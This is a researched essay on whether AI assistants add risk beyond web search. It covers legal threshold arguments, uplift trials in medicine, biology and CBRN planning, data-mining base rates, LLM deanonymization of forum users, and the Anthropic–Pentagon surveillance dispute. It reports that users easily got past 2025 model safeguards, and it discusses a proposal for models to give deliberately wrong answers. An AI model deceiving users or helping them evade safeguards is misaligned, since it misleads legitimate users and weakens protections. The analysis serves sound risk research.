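Anthropic did not expect these methods to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had studied Claude's August paper, released a proof he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day. The mathematician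 Daniel Litt commented that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

Shalizi wrote in 2025 that markets and bureaucracies achieve things that no individual mind could. He said he had no idea what such feats might be for large models, if they were capable of any, but that maybe people would find out. A correct proof that nobody yet understands is a good candidate for such a feat.

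These proofs make Shalizi's phrase "a new form of information retrieval" seem too narrow, because Claude could not retrieve information that nobody had. They are weaker evidence against the wider view he shares with Farrell, Gopnik and Evans. No document contained the price of copper pipe either until the market produced it, and that price depends on facts that no single buyer or seller knows. So the proofs distinguish language models from libraries and search engines, but producing something new is not enough to distinguish them from markets.

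### The horse ride and the flight to the moon

Someone could argue that an assistant differs in kind from a search engine even if it only does much more of the same thing. The US Supreme Court used a similar argument about mobile phones in *Riley v. California* (2014). Police had stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags and arrested him after finding two handguns under the bonnet. They searched his smartphone without a warrant, and prosecutors used photographs from it to help convict him over an earlier shooting.

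Under the existing rule, police could search the things an arrested person was carrying, and the Court had once applied this to a cigarette packet. The US government argued that searching a phone's data was "materially indistinguishable" from searching a wallet or a purse. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was like calling a horse ride "materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon". Both take a traveller somewhere, but he saw little other reason to group them.

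Roberts then went back to the reasons for the old rule, which let police search pockets to find weapons and to stop people from destroying evidence. Data cannot injure an officer, and police who have seized a phone can switch it off or put it in a foil bag that blocks radio signals while they apply for a warrant. The rule also rested on the assumption that searching someone's pockets adds little to the loss of privacy from the arrest itself, which is true largely because pockets are small. The best-selling smartphone of 2014 held 16 gigabytes, enough for millions of pages of text. Someone carrying that much on paper would have needed a trunk, and the Court already required police to get a warrant to search one.

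Put generally, the argument runs like this:

1. A rule relies on something being small, slow or rare.
2. A new technology makes it large, fast or common.
3. The reason for the rule no longer holds.
4. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to the new technology therefore has to justify it afresh.

On this account, a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind when it is large enough to remove the reason for a rule.

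The comparison between a horseback ride and a flight to the moon illustrates this poorly, because adding more horses never produces a rocket, whereas a phone's photo collection is like a wallet with a great many photos in it. Roberts seems to have had both kinds of difference in mind, since he wrote that phones differ from other objects both quantitatively and qualitatively. He gave browsing histories and minute-by-minute location records as examples of qualitative differences.

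As a compromise, California proposed that police could look at anything on a phone that they could have found in pre-digital form, such as photographs. The Court rejected this, partly because nobody carries so many different things on paper, and partly because judges would have to decide which computer file resembled which physical object. People reason the same way as California when they say that each fact in an AI assistant's answer was already online. They may be right about every fact, but they can still overlook an important change if the work of finding and combining those facts used to hold users back.

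### How much more is enough

This argument can prove too much, because nearly every product improves by degrees. The same 2014 smartphone was also sold with 64 gigabytes, four times the standard capacity, and the Court did not suggest a separate rule for the larger version. If a big increase is enough, and nobody has to say how big, a critic can call any faster search engine or larger library different in kind, and a defender can just as easily deny it. Comparing a horse with a moon rocket does not help decide the cases in between.

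The US Supreme Court did not name a number either. Its decision also covered the flip phone of a second man, Brima Wurie, because the judges wanted one clear rule for the police, even though flip phones generally did much less than smartphones. Later that year, Canada's Supreme Court let police search an arrested person's phone without a warrant if the search was truly connected with the arrest and officers kept detailed notes. Canadians and Americans were carrying much the same phones, so the amount of data on them could not settle the matter by itself. The judges also had to weigh privacy against the needs of the police.

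This objection defeats the bare claim that AI advice must be different in kind because it is so much faster or better than search. It is less effective against someone who names a rule, the fact that the rule relies on, and the evidence that would show the fact had changed, which makes a claim that evidence could refute. Suppose a government allows the open sale of certain technical handbooks because only trained people can use them. An assistant is different in kind if it enables untrained people to do what used to require the training, but a search engine that finds the same handbooks twice as fast probably isn't.

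The drawback is that this settles the question for only one rule at a time, so the same assistant could be a search engine under one law and not under another. That may disappoint people who hoped for a single answer, but legislators have to write rules one at a time anyway.

Anyone who holds that an AI tool stays the same kind of thing as Google, however powerful it becomes, also has to defend a claim about thresholds, which is that none exists. If we judge by mechanism, this could be true, since a system can improve enormously without changing how it works. If we judge by rules, it is much harder to believe, because it would mean that no rule for search engines depends on how much time, skill and effort people need to use what they find. The old rule about searching pockets depended on how little a pocket could hold, which became a problem only once people carried phones.

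## What people achieve with a model and with internet search

When an AI assistant gives someone harmful information, a common defence is that the information was already on the internet. OpenAI has used this defence in court. The claim is often true, but to judge the assistant we need to know how much more harm people can do with it than with a search engine.

This is the assistant's marginal risk, the expected harm it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Expected harm is the product of four numbers:

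expected harm = people with intent × share who attempt × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 10,000 people want to cause a certain kind of harm. With a search engine, 1% of them try and 1% of the attempts succeed, so the expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If an assistant triples the number of attempts and doubles each attempt's chance of success, the expected number becomes 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 6. If every success does equal harm, the assistant's marginal risk is the harm from five additional successes. An observer might not notice much change, since 97% of these people still never try and 98% of attempts still fail.

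The fact that information was already online doesn't show that an assistant adds no risk by repeating it. The assistant can raise a user's chance of success by picking out the right facts. It can also lower that chance if the user believes a wrong answer that they would have caught while comparing web pages, in which case its marginal risk may even be negative.

Trials can measure a model's uplift, the change in the chance of success, by giving the same task to people with the model and people with only internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends always naming the AI system, the people, the outcome and the comparison, because some researchers use "uplift" for any improvement and others only for dangerous ones. These trials can't measure how many people would attempt the task on their own, because researchers recruit the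 participants and ask them to try. If a model tripled the number of attempts just by making advice quicker to get, the trial would not detect the increase.

### Choosing a car with a model that makes mistakes

Much of the evidence comes from harmless tasks. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people pretended to run a delivery business. In each of five rounds, they had to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine that returned links. Others got answers in sentences from a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI large language model (LLM).

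People using the model took an average of 1.6 minutes per round, compared with 3.4 for people using the search engine. Model users asked fewer questions but included more in each one. In the first four rounds, they chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 92% for search engine users, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For the fifth round, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong. Participants needed the cargo space with the rear seats folded down, but the model often gave the figure with the seats up, which made the roomiest car look like the smallest. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the model. Everyone who got a wrong answer from the model chose the wrong car, and nobody asked it again to check. Afterwards, the model's users rated its results about as reliable as the search engine's users rated theirs, and enjoyed the task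 much more.

Researchers call it overreliance when people follow a tool's wrong answer. The 47% measures how rarely people notice an error, not how often a model makes one. If one question in ten led the model to make such an error, and the two groups did equally well on the rest, the model's users would be right about five percentage points less often but would take half the time. The time saved could be worth the lower accuracy for someone comparing cars, but might not be for someone comparing medicines.

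In a second experiment with 120 people, some saw a figure in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard question, accuracy was 26% without colours and between 53% and 58% with them, largely because people who saw a red figure asked again.

These experiments date from spring 2023 and used a tool that could not hold a conversation or show its sources. Today's assistants can search the web and link to the pages they used, so a careful user has more ways to catch an error.

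### Knowing less after an easier search

Many users don't open the links a model gives them. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants on what people learn from models and from web search. One experiment, with about 800 participants, used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

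People who learned about a topic from a model's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who followed web links, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun think this is because people who search have to find and combine sources themselves, which people who read a summary don't have to do.

The participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice written after using a model less helpful, informative and trustworthy than the advice written after a web search, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

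People may behave differently outside experiments. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) studied people's ordinary browsing and found that model use was associated with more exploration of the web. This doesn't show that models cause people to explore more, since curious people may do more of both.

Deep knowledge matters more for following a long procedure than for choosing a car, which takes one correct answer that the buyer can forget the next day. A person following a procedure has to notice when it is going wrong and know what to change. Melumad and Yun suggest that models may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things. If they are right, this limits how much models help with misuse that takes weeks of practical work.

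### Medical advice that got lost in conversation

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten cases, one of them about a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Each participant imagined being the patient, named possible conditions, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each talked to a different model. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

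When the researchers gave the models the full cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The people without models had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the group without models.

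People who used a model were worse at naming a condition than people who did not. Much of the models' knowledge went unused because people described their cases badly. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct ones. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

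These models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial still undermines the assumption that a model with expert knowledge makes its users perform like experts. It also suggests that overreliance is not the only problem, because many of these patients failed to use good answers, whereas the people choosing cars accepted bad ones. In both trials people had trouble telling good answers from bad, and a person who wants to misuse a model can have the same trouble.

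### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Many researchers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help in a real laboratory. Earlier studies by RAND and OpenAI in 2024 tested only written plans and information-gathering, and RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without a model.

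In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Half the participants could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

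Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to models about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The results for single tasks, which Active Site published in its own summary, look somewhat better for the models:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
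|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |

None of the differences in the last four tasks was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided these four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the model group than in the other group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. Models often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA but gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells.

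The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The same few people seem to have done well at several tasks. Only those who had grown cells could attempt the virus. If success with the virus had otherwise been unrelated to success with the DNA, about 2% of the internet group (0.18 × 0.12) and 3% of the model group (0.16 × 0.18) would have finished all three core tasks. The actual figures were roughly 7% and 5%. With so few people finishing, the results depended heavily on which group the most able participants happened to be in.

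### Large gains at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much bigger effect when people worked only at a computer. The researchers, mostly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked with either several models or only the internet.

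Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, so people with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. A 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which is a chance of 18%.

Novices with models beat novices with the internet on seven of the eight question sets, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices with the internet 5%, though the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which is consistent with the medical trial.

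The set on which models didn't help is the most revealing for the comparison with search. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference too small to favor either. Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper turned a search for literature into an exercise in reading. If so, the models helped on the other sets partly by finding the right document, as an ideal search engine would. This is only one result, and it is less reliable because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

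But finding documents can't be the whole explanation. The researchers used software to analyse the participants' written responses and found that major corrections of errors were 37 percentage points more common with models, though the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 67 points. Even so, the result suggests that models gave some help that a list of links doesn't, such as spotting the faulty step in a calculation.

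### How both results can be true

Answering a question with a known answer mainly requires knowledge, while laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos can show techniques that are hard to describe. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

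How much time people have could also matter. We can think of the chance of success as the chance of knowing what to do times the chance of doing it properly. In a few hours at a computer, a model might raise the chance of knowing what to do from 5% to 18%, and the chance of doing it properly hardly matters. Over eight weeks, people with only the internet can learn a lot too. Suppose that 80% of them work out what to do, compared with 95% of people with a model, and that 7% of those who know what to do then succeed. The model raises the chance of success from 5.6% to about 6.7%, a difference far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

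But if only 5% of people with the internet could work out what to do, compared with 18% of people with a model, the success rate would rise from 0.35% to 1.26%, the same proportional increase as at the computer. How much a model adds to the risk of a particular harm therefore depends on what is stopping people now. Zhang and colleagues' results are the better guide when people lack knowledge, and Active Site's are the better guide when they lack practical skill.

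### Untrained people, small numbers and old models

Some critics think these trials test the wrong people. Someone with partial training may benefit from a better model well before a novice does, because they know what to ask and can often recognise a wrong answer, which the patients in the medical trial struggled to do. Past attackers have had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

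Novices matter because there are so many of them. If a country has a thousand novices for every expert, and the same share of each group tries to cause harm, experts are the greater danger only if they are more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. That is quite possible, since a novice's chance of success may be close to zero. A trial that finds no gain for novices doesn't measure the effect on people with intermediate skill, who may need only a little help.

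The low completion rates also left the laboratory trial with little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the same ratio applied to the imaginary 10,000 people who began with one expected success, their expected number of successes could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, even if no more of them tried. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold increase, which some people might have expected from the models' exam results, but poor evidence against a doubling.

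Both studies used models from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reports a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. Better test scores don't automatically help novices, as the medical trial showed, but a model that made fewer mistakes about DNA could have removed one of the obstacles in the laboratory study. Users may also improve with practice. Participants in that study had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

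Safeguards could reduce the help people get from a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models describes a general-use version, Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards prevent it from performing certain high-risk biology tasks. Hong and colleagues tested models without such filters, so their trial shows the models' capabilities rather than the help a customer could get. It is uncertain how well safeguards work. In the computer study, nearly 90% of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards in place in 2025.

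Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a malicious user more than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. This safety measure would depend on users trusting the model too much. It would also mislead students and researchers who ask for legitimate reasons, and they would be no better at noticing the error than the people choosing cars.

### Trials of newer models

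The largest later trial covers only planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, asked 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials. Some used only a traditional search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

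The researchers decided in advance what would count as material uplift. A score had to improve by at least a tenth of its scale, the improvement had to be statistically significant, and both had to hold for new plans as well as revised ones. By this standard, the model gave material uplift for radiological attacks but not for the other three kinds of attack. After further training and the addition of better filters, the model no longer exceeded the limits on a retest.

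The experts also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert's. They said yes for 69% of the chemical attack plans made with the model and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model's instructions can evidently be as good as an expert's without adding much to what people get from search, so developers who test only the quality of a model's answers could overestimate its marginal risk.

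The standard may also miss real effects. A model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would fail the test for material uplift, though someone planning an attack would need its help only once. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades reflect experts' opinions about what would work.

Reflection, an AI developer, used a different comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It tested whether novices could write a better plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with its new model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, a model already available. The trial was small, one result was an outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The comparison can't establish that by itself, because both models could be much better than a search engine.

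Reflection's choice makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model. If people can already use Kimi K3, the new model's marginal risk is whatever it adds to the existing tools, including Kimi K3. But this doesn't show whether AI assistants are more dangerous than internet search. That comparison is also getting harder to make, because search engines now show AI summaries. The researchers in the laboratory trial blocked these summaries, and those in the computer study had participants switch to a view without them.

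Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large change. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each raises a novice's chance of success by 15% over the previous model. Each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together the five releases have doubled the chance (1.15^5 ≈ 2.01). A trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss each 15% increase.

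## Data mining and the combining of scattered records

The trials in biology and medicine tested how much a model helps people who lack knowledge. Government agencies can get billions of records about people, but they often lack the staff to read them. Data mining was an early answer to that shortage, and it ran into an arithmetic problem that affects any search for something rare.

### Two ways to look for a terrorist

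After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials considered searching large databases for patterns that might reveal terrorists before they struck. Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this was a mistake. In what they called subject-based analysis, investigators start with a known suspect and follow links to other people and things. In pattern-based analysis, investigators have no suspect and search everyone's records for a statistical profile.

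Jonas and Harper thought following known suspects might have stopped the September 11 attacks. By March 2000 the CIA knew that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia, had flown to Los Angeles. His name and address were in the San Diego phone book. He and another hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, used their real names to get California driving licences, and members of the group shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card. But when the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it assigned one agent, who had never had a counterterrorism lead. Jonas and Harper believed that even a private investigator with a commercial records service might have found both men easily, though they admitted they had the benefit of hindsight.

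They did not object to pattern-based analysis in marketing. A shop that mails leaflets to the households most like its existing customers may get replies from only a few per cent, but each wasted leaflet costs little. A fruitless terrorism investigation is far more expensive, and it also harms the person investigated.

### Three million false alarms

An imaginary test shows how large the waste can be. A country of 300 million people contains 3,000 real terrorists, so the base rate, the share of the population that really has the property, is 1 in 100,000. The test flags 99% of the terrorists and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

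terrorists flagged: 3,000 × 0.99 = 2,970

innocent people flagged: 299,997,000 × 0.01 ≈ 3,000,000

Only about one in 1,000 people flagged is a terrorist, although the test sounds excellent. It wrongly flags just 1% of innocent people, but they outnumber terrorists so heavily that this 1% is still a thousand times the total number of terrorists.

The same result follows from a general rule about odds:

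odds after a flag = odds before × (share of targets flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

Here a flag multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. Because the odds start at 1 to 99,999, they rise only to about 1 to 1,010.

If an investigator needs an hour for each flagged file, three million files will occupy about 1,500 investigators for a year. Harper (2007) told a US Senate committee that false alarms like these would expose Americans to investigation for lawful behaviour.

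A second test can help greatly if it is as accurate as the first, independent of it, and applied only to the flagged files. A third test then checks the files that remain.

| | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 2,970 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After two tests | 2,940 | 30,000 | 9% |
| After three tests | 2,911 | 300 | 91% |

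In 2006, the obvious second test was to have a person read the file. A language model can now read emails, bank statements and travel records and write an opinion on each case. In a study described below, using a model to investigate online profiles cost $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, an agency could have three million files read for $3 million to $12 million. The 1,500 investigators would take a year and cost $150 million, at $100,000 each. Real case files may be longer and cost more to process, but the saving could still make an unmanageable number of flags manageable.

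### Why a second reading may repeat the first mistake

The fall from three million false alarms to 30,000 depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. That is hard to believe when both tests use the same records, because the first test picks out the innocent people whose records look bad. An aid worker who often flies to a war zone, sends money there and phones people whom the police are watching will look suspicious both to a statistical model and to a language model that reads the file. If a clerk has merged the files of two people with the same name, both tests will use the same false history.

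If the second test wrongly confirms 20% of the flags on innocent people, about 600,000 false alarms remain, and only one flag in 205 is correct. A third test by a similar model might remove few of them. An agency usually needs new information for a more independent test, and getting it through an interview or a home search, for example, is expensive and intrusive.

The test's accuracy is also hard to measure. An agency can estimate how often the test flags innocent people by trying it on a random sample, but there are few known attackers to show how often it catches real ones. Even if the test flagged all 20 attackers in a trial, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

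Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, thought that critics of data mining had misunderstood how agencies would use it. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted that attacks are rare but pointed out that the activities that precede them, including identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases, are more common. Analysts can build a separate model for each activity and combine the results. This is a good answer to the complaint that there have been too few attacks to learn from. It helps less with false alarms, because an ordinary smuggler might use a false name, move money and buy weapons, and set off all three models without planning an attack.

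Taipale also argued that any appreciable improvement on chance helps an agency use its staff better. The imaginary test easily meets that standard, since a flagged person is 99 times as likely to be a terrorist as someone chosen at random. But investigators don't choose people at random. They have leads, like the ones the FBI neglected in 2001, and three million flags could distract them from these. Taipale wanted agencies to treat a flag only as a reason for further screening, never as proof of guilt. That would protect people from punishment but not from the screening itself, which was part of Harper's complaint.

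His best point is that the line between the two kinds of analysis is not always clear. A frequent-flyer number shared with a known terrorist is a strong lead, and the search for it begins with a suspect. But to find out who shares the number, an agency may have to search the records of passengers whom nobody suspects.

### What judges have said about putting the pieces together

An agency that has already chosen a person to investigate can also combine that person's records, each harmless separately, into a revealing profile, a practice called aggregation. The base rate doesn't hinder this, because the agency isn't trying to pick a few unknown people out of millions.

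In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered whether releasing a compilation of scattered public records could invade someone's privacy. Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, a businessman. Many entries in such a record are already public in a courthouse or police station somewhere. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a computerised summary in one place still differs vastly from files that someone might find by searching the whole country. He thought people had a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of scattered records. The decision let the government withhold the summary but did not stop the FBI from compiling one.

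In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches, but the majority based its decision on the physical attachment of the device. Two concurring opinions dealt with the tracking itself. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three colleagues, wrote that four weeks of constant surveillance would once have required a large team of agents, and that this difficulty had protected privacy more than the law had. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a full record of someone's trips can reveal their politics, religion and sex life, even though anyone could have seen each trip.

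A Supreme Court majority adopted this concern in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records from Timothy Carpenter's phone companies, with about 100 location points a day. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. Five of the nine justices refused to apply it. Since that decision, police have conducted a search when they access "days or months" of such records, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

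The Court went further on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police used a "geofence warrant" to ask Google which phones had been nearby at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Court ruled six to three that constitutional privacy protection covers this information, even for users who had opted into Google's location history. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Alito dissented. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid.

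ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the police in *Chatrie* asked for only two hours of data. Two hours reveal much less than the four weeks in *Jones*, so aggregation over time can't explain why the record deserves protection. The decision therefore protects location records more directly than the earlier opinions did. A geofence also resembles pattern-based analysis, because it begins with a place instead of a suspect and includes everyone who was there.

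### Records that the government can buy

The police in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* demanded data from companies, but agencies can also buy it. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that data brokers collect locations and browsing histories from phone apps and advertising markets, and that the US Defense Department is one of their customers. They cite a 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which found that agencies classed such data as "publicly available information" and believed they could analyse it without a warrant. The report also warned that people could misuse the data to pry into private lives.

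The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT focused on this gap in a court brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argued that no federal statute stops agencies from buying data that they would need a warrant or court order to demand. The groups filed the brief three months before *Chatrie*, which may strengthen their position, since a location record is equally revealing whether an agency demands it or buys it. But Google did not sell Chatrie's data to the police, so a government lawyer can still argue that a purchase is different.

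Governments have legitimate uses for the records they buy from data brokers. Bang and Gallagher mention intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, and note that government task forces have warned for decades against neglecting open sources. Brokers also sell to other customers, so banning only government purchases would leave the same records available to companies and perhaps to foreign governments.

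### Putting names to pseudonyms

Public forum posts are another source that needs no warrant. Many people write under pseudonyms and reveal a little about themselves each time, such as a city, a former employer or a favourite film. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can identify these people.

The researchers first used an agent that could search the web. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. A model first removed names, links and other direct identifiers. For ethical reasons, the researchers used these accounts instead of real pseudonymous ones. The agent identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for most of the rest. It also tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted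 interviews about their work. It seemed to get nine right and two wrong, but the researchers had to judge these matches themselves and could not be certain.

They then built a system that could compare many accounts at once. It summarised what each account revealed, found similar accounts, and had a model choose the most likely match and rate its confidence. The researchers could accept only confident matches, which meant fewer mistakes but also fewer people found. The table gives the share of people found when 99% of the accepted matches were right.

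| Task | People to find | Accounts to choose from | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third |

An older method, which compared lists of attributes without a language model, found 0.1% of the people in the LinkedIn task. The film task was hard because nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. When 90% of the matches were correct, the researchers found 3% of the users with one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

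Lermen and colleagues warn that people who link their accounts probably care less about anonymity than most, so a real attacker would find a smaller share. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less. But everyone in these tests had a matching account to find, and the base rate matters here as much as in the search for terrorists. In the LinkedIn task, roughly one search in 200 ended in a wrong match. If an investigator searched for 100,000 people, only 1,000 of whom had an account on the forum, and the system made wrong matches at the same rate for everyone, it would match about 450 people correctly and about 450 wrongly. About half of its matches would be wrong, compared with 1% in the test.

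So the method is more dangerous than these figures for the general public suggest when an investigator already has reason to connect someone with a forum. Innocent people who are wrongly matched may also have to explain posts they never wrote.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, quarreled publicly over the use of AI on purchased data. The department had used special versions of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department saw no security risk in these limits at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance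 and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would cut it off from defence work, or use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

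Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can then turn "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He argued that if such mass surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up. He had also privately warned the department that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

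Anthropic accepted some uses of Claude for surveillance. Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that it agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which has its own legal controls. But the company refused to let the department collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. The surveillance part of the dispute was therefore about aggregating data in the area that the law regulates least.

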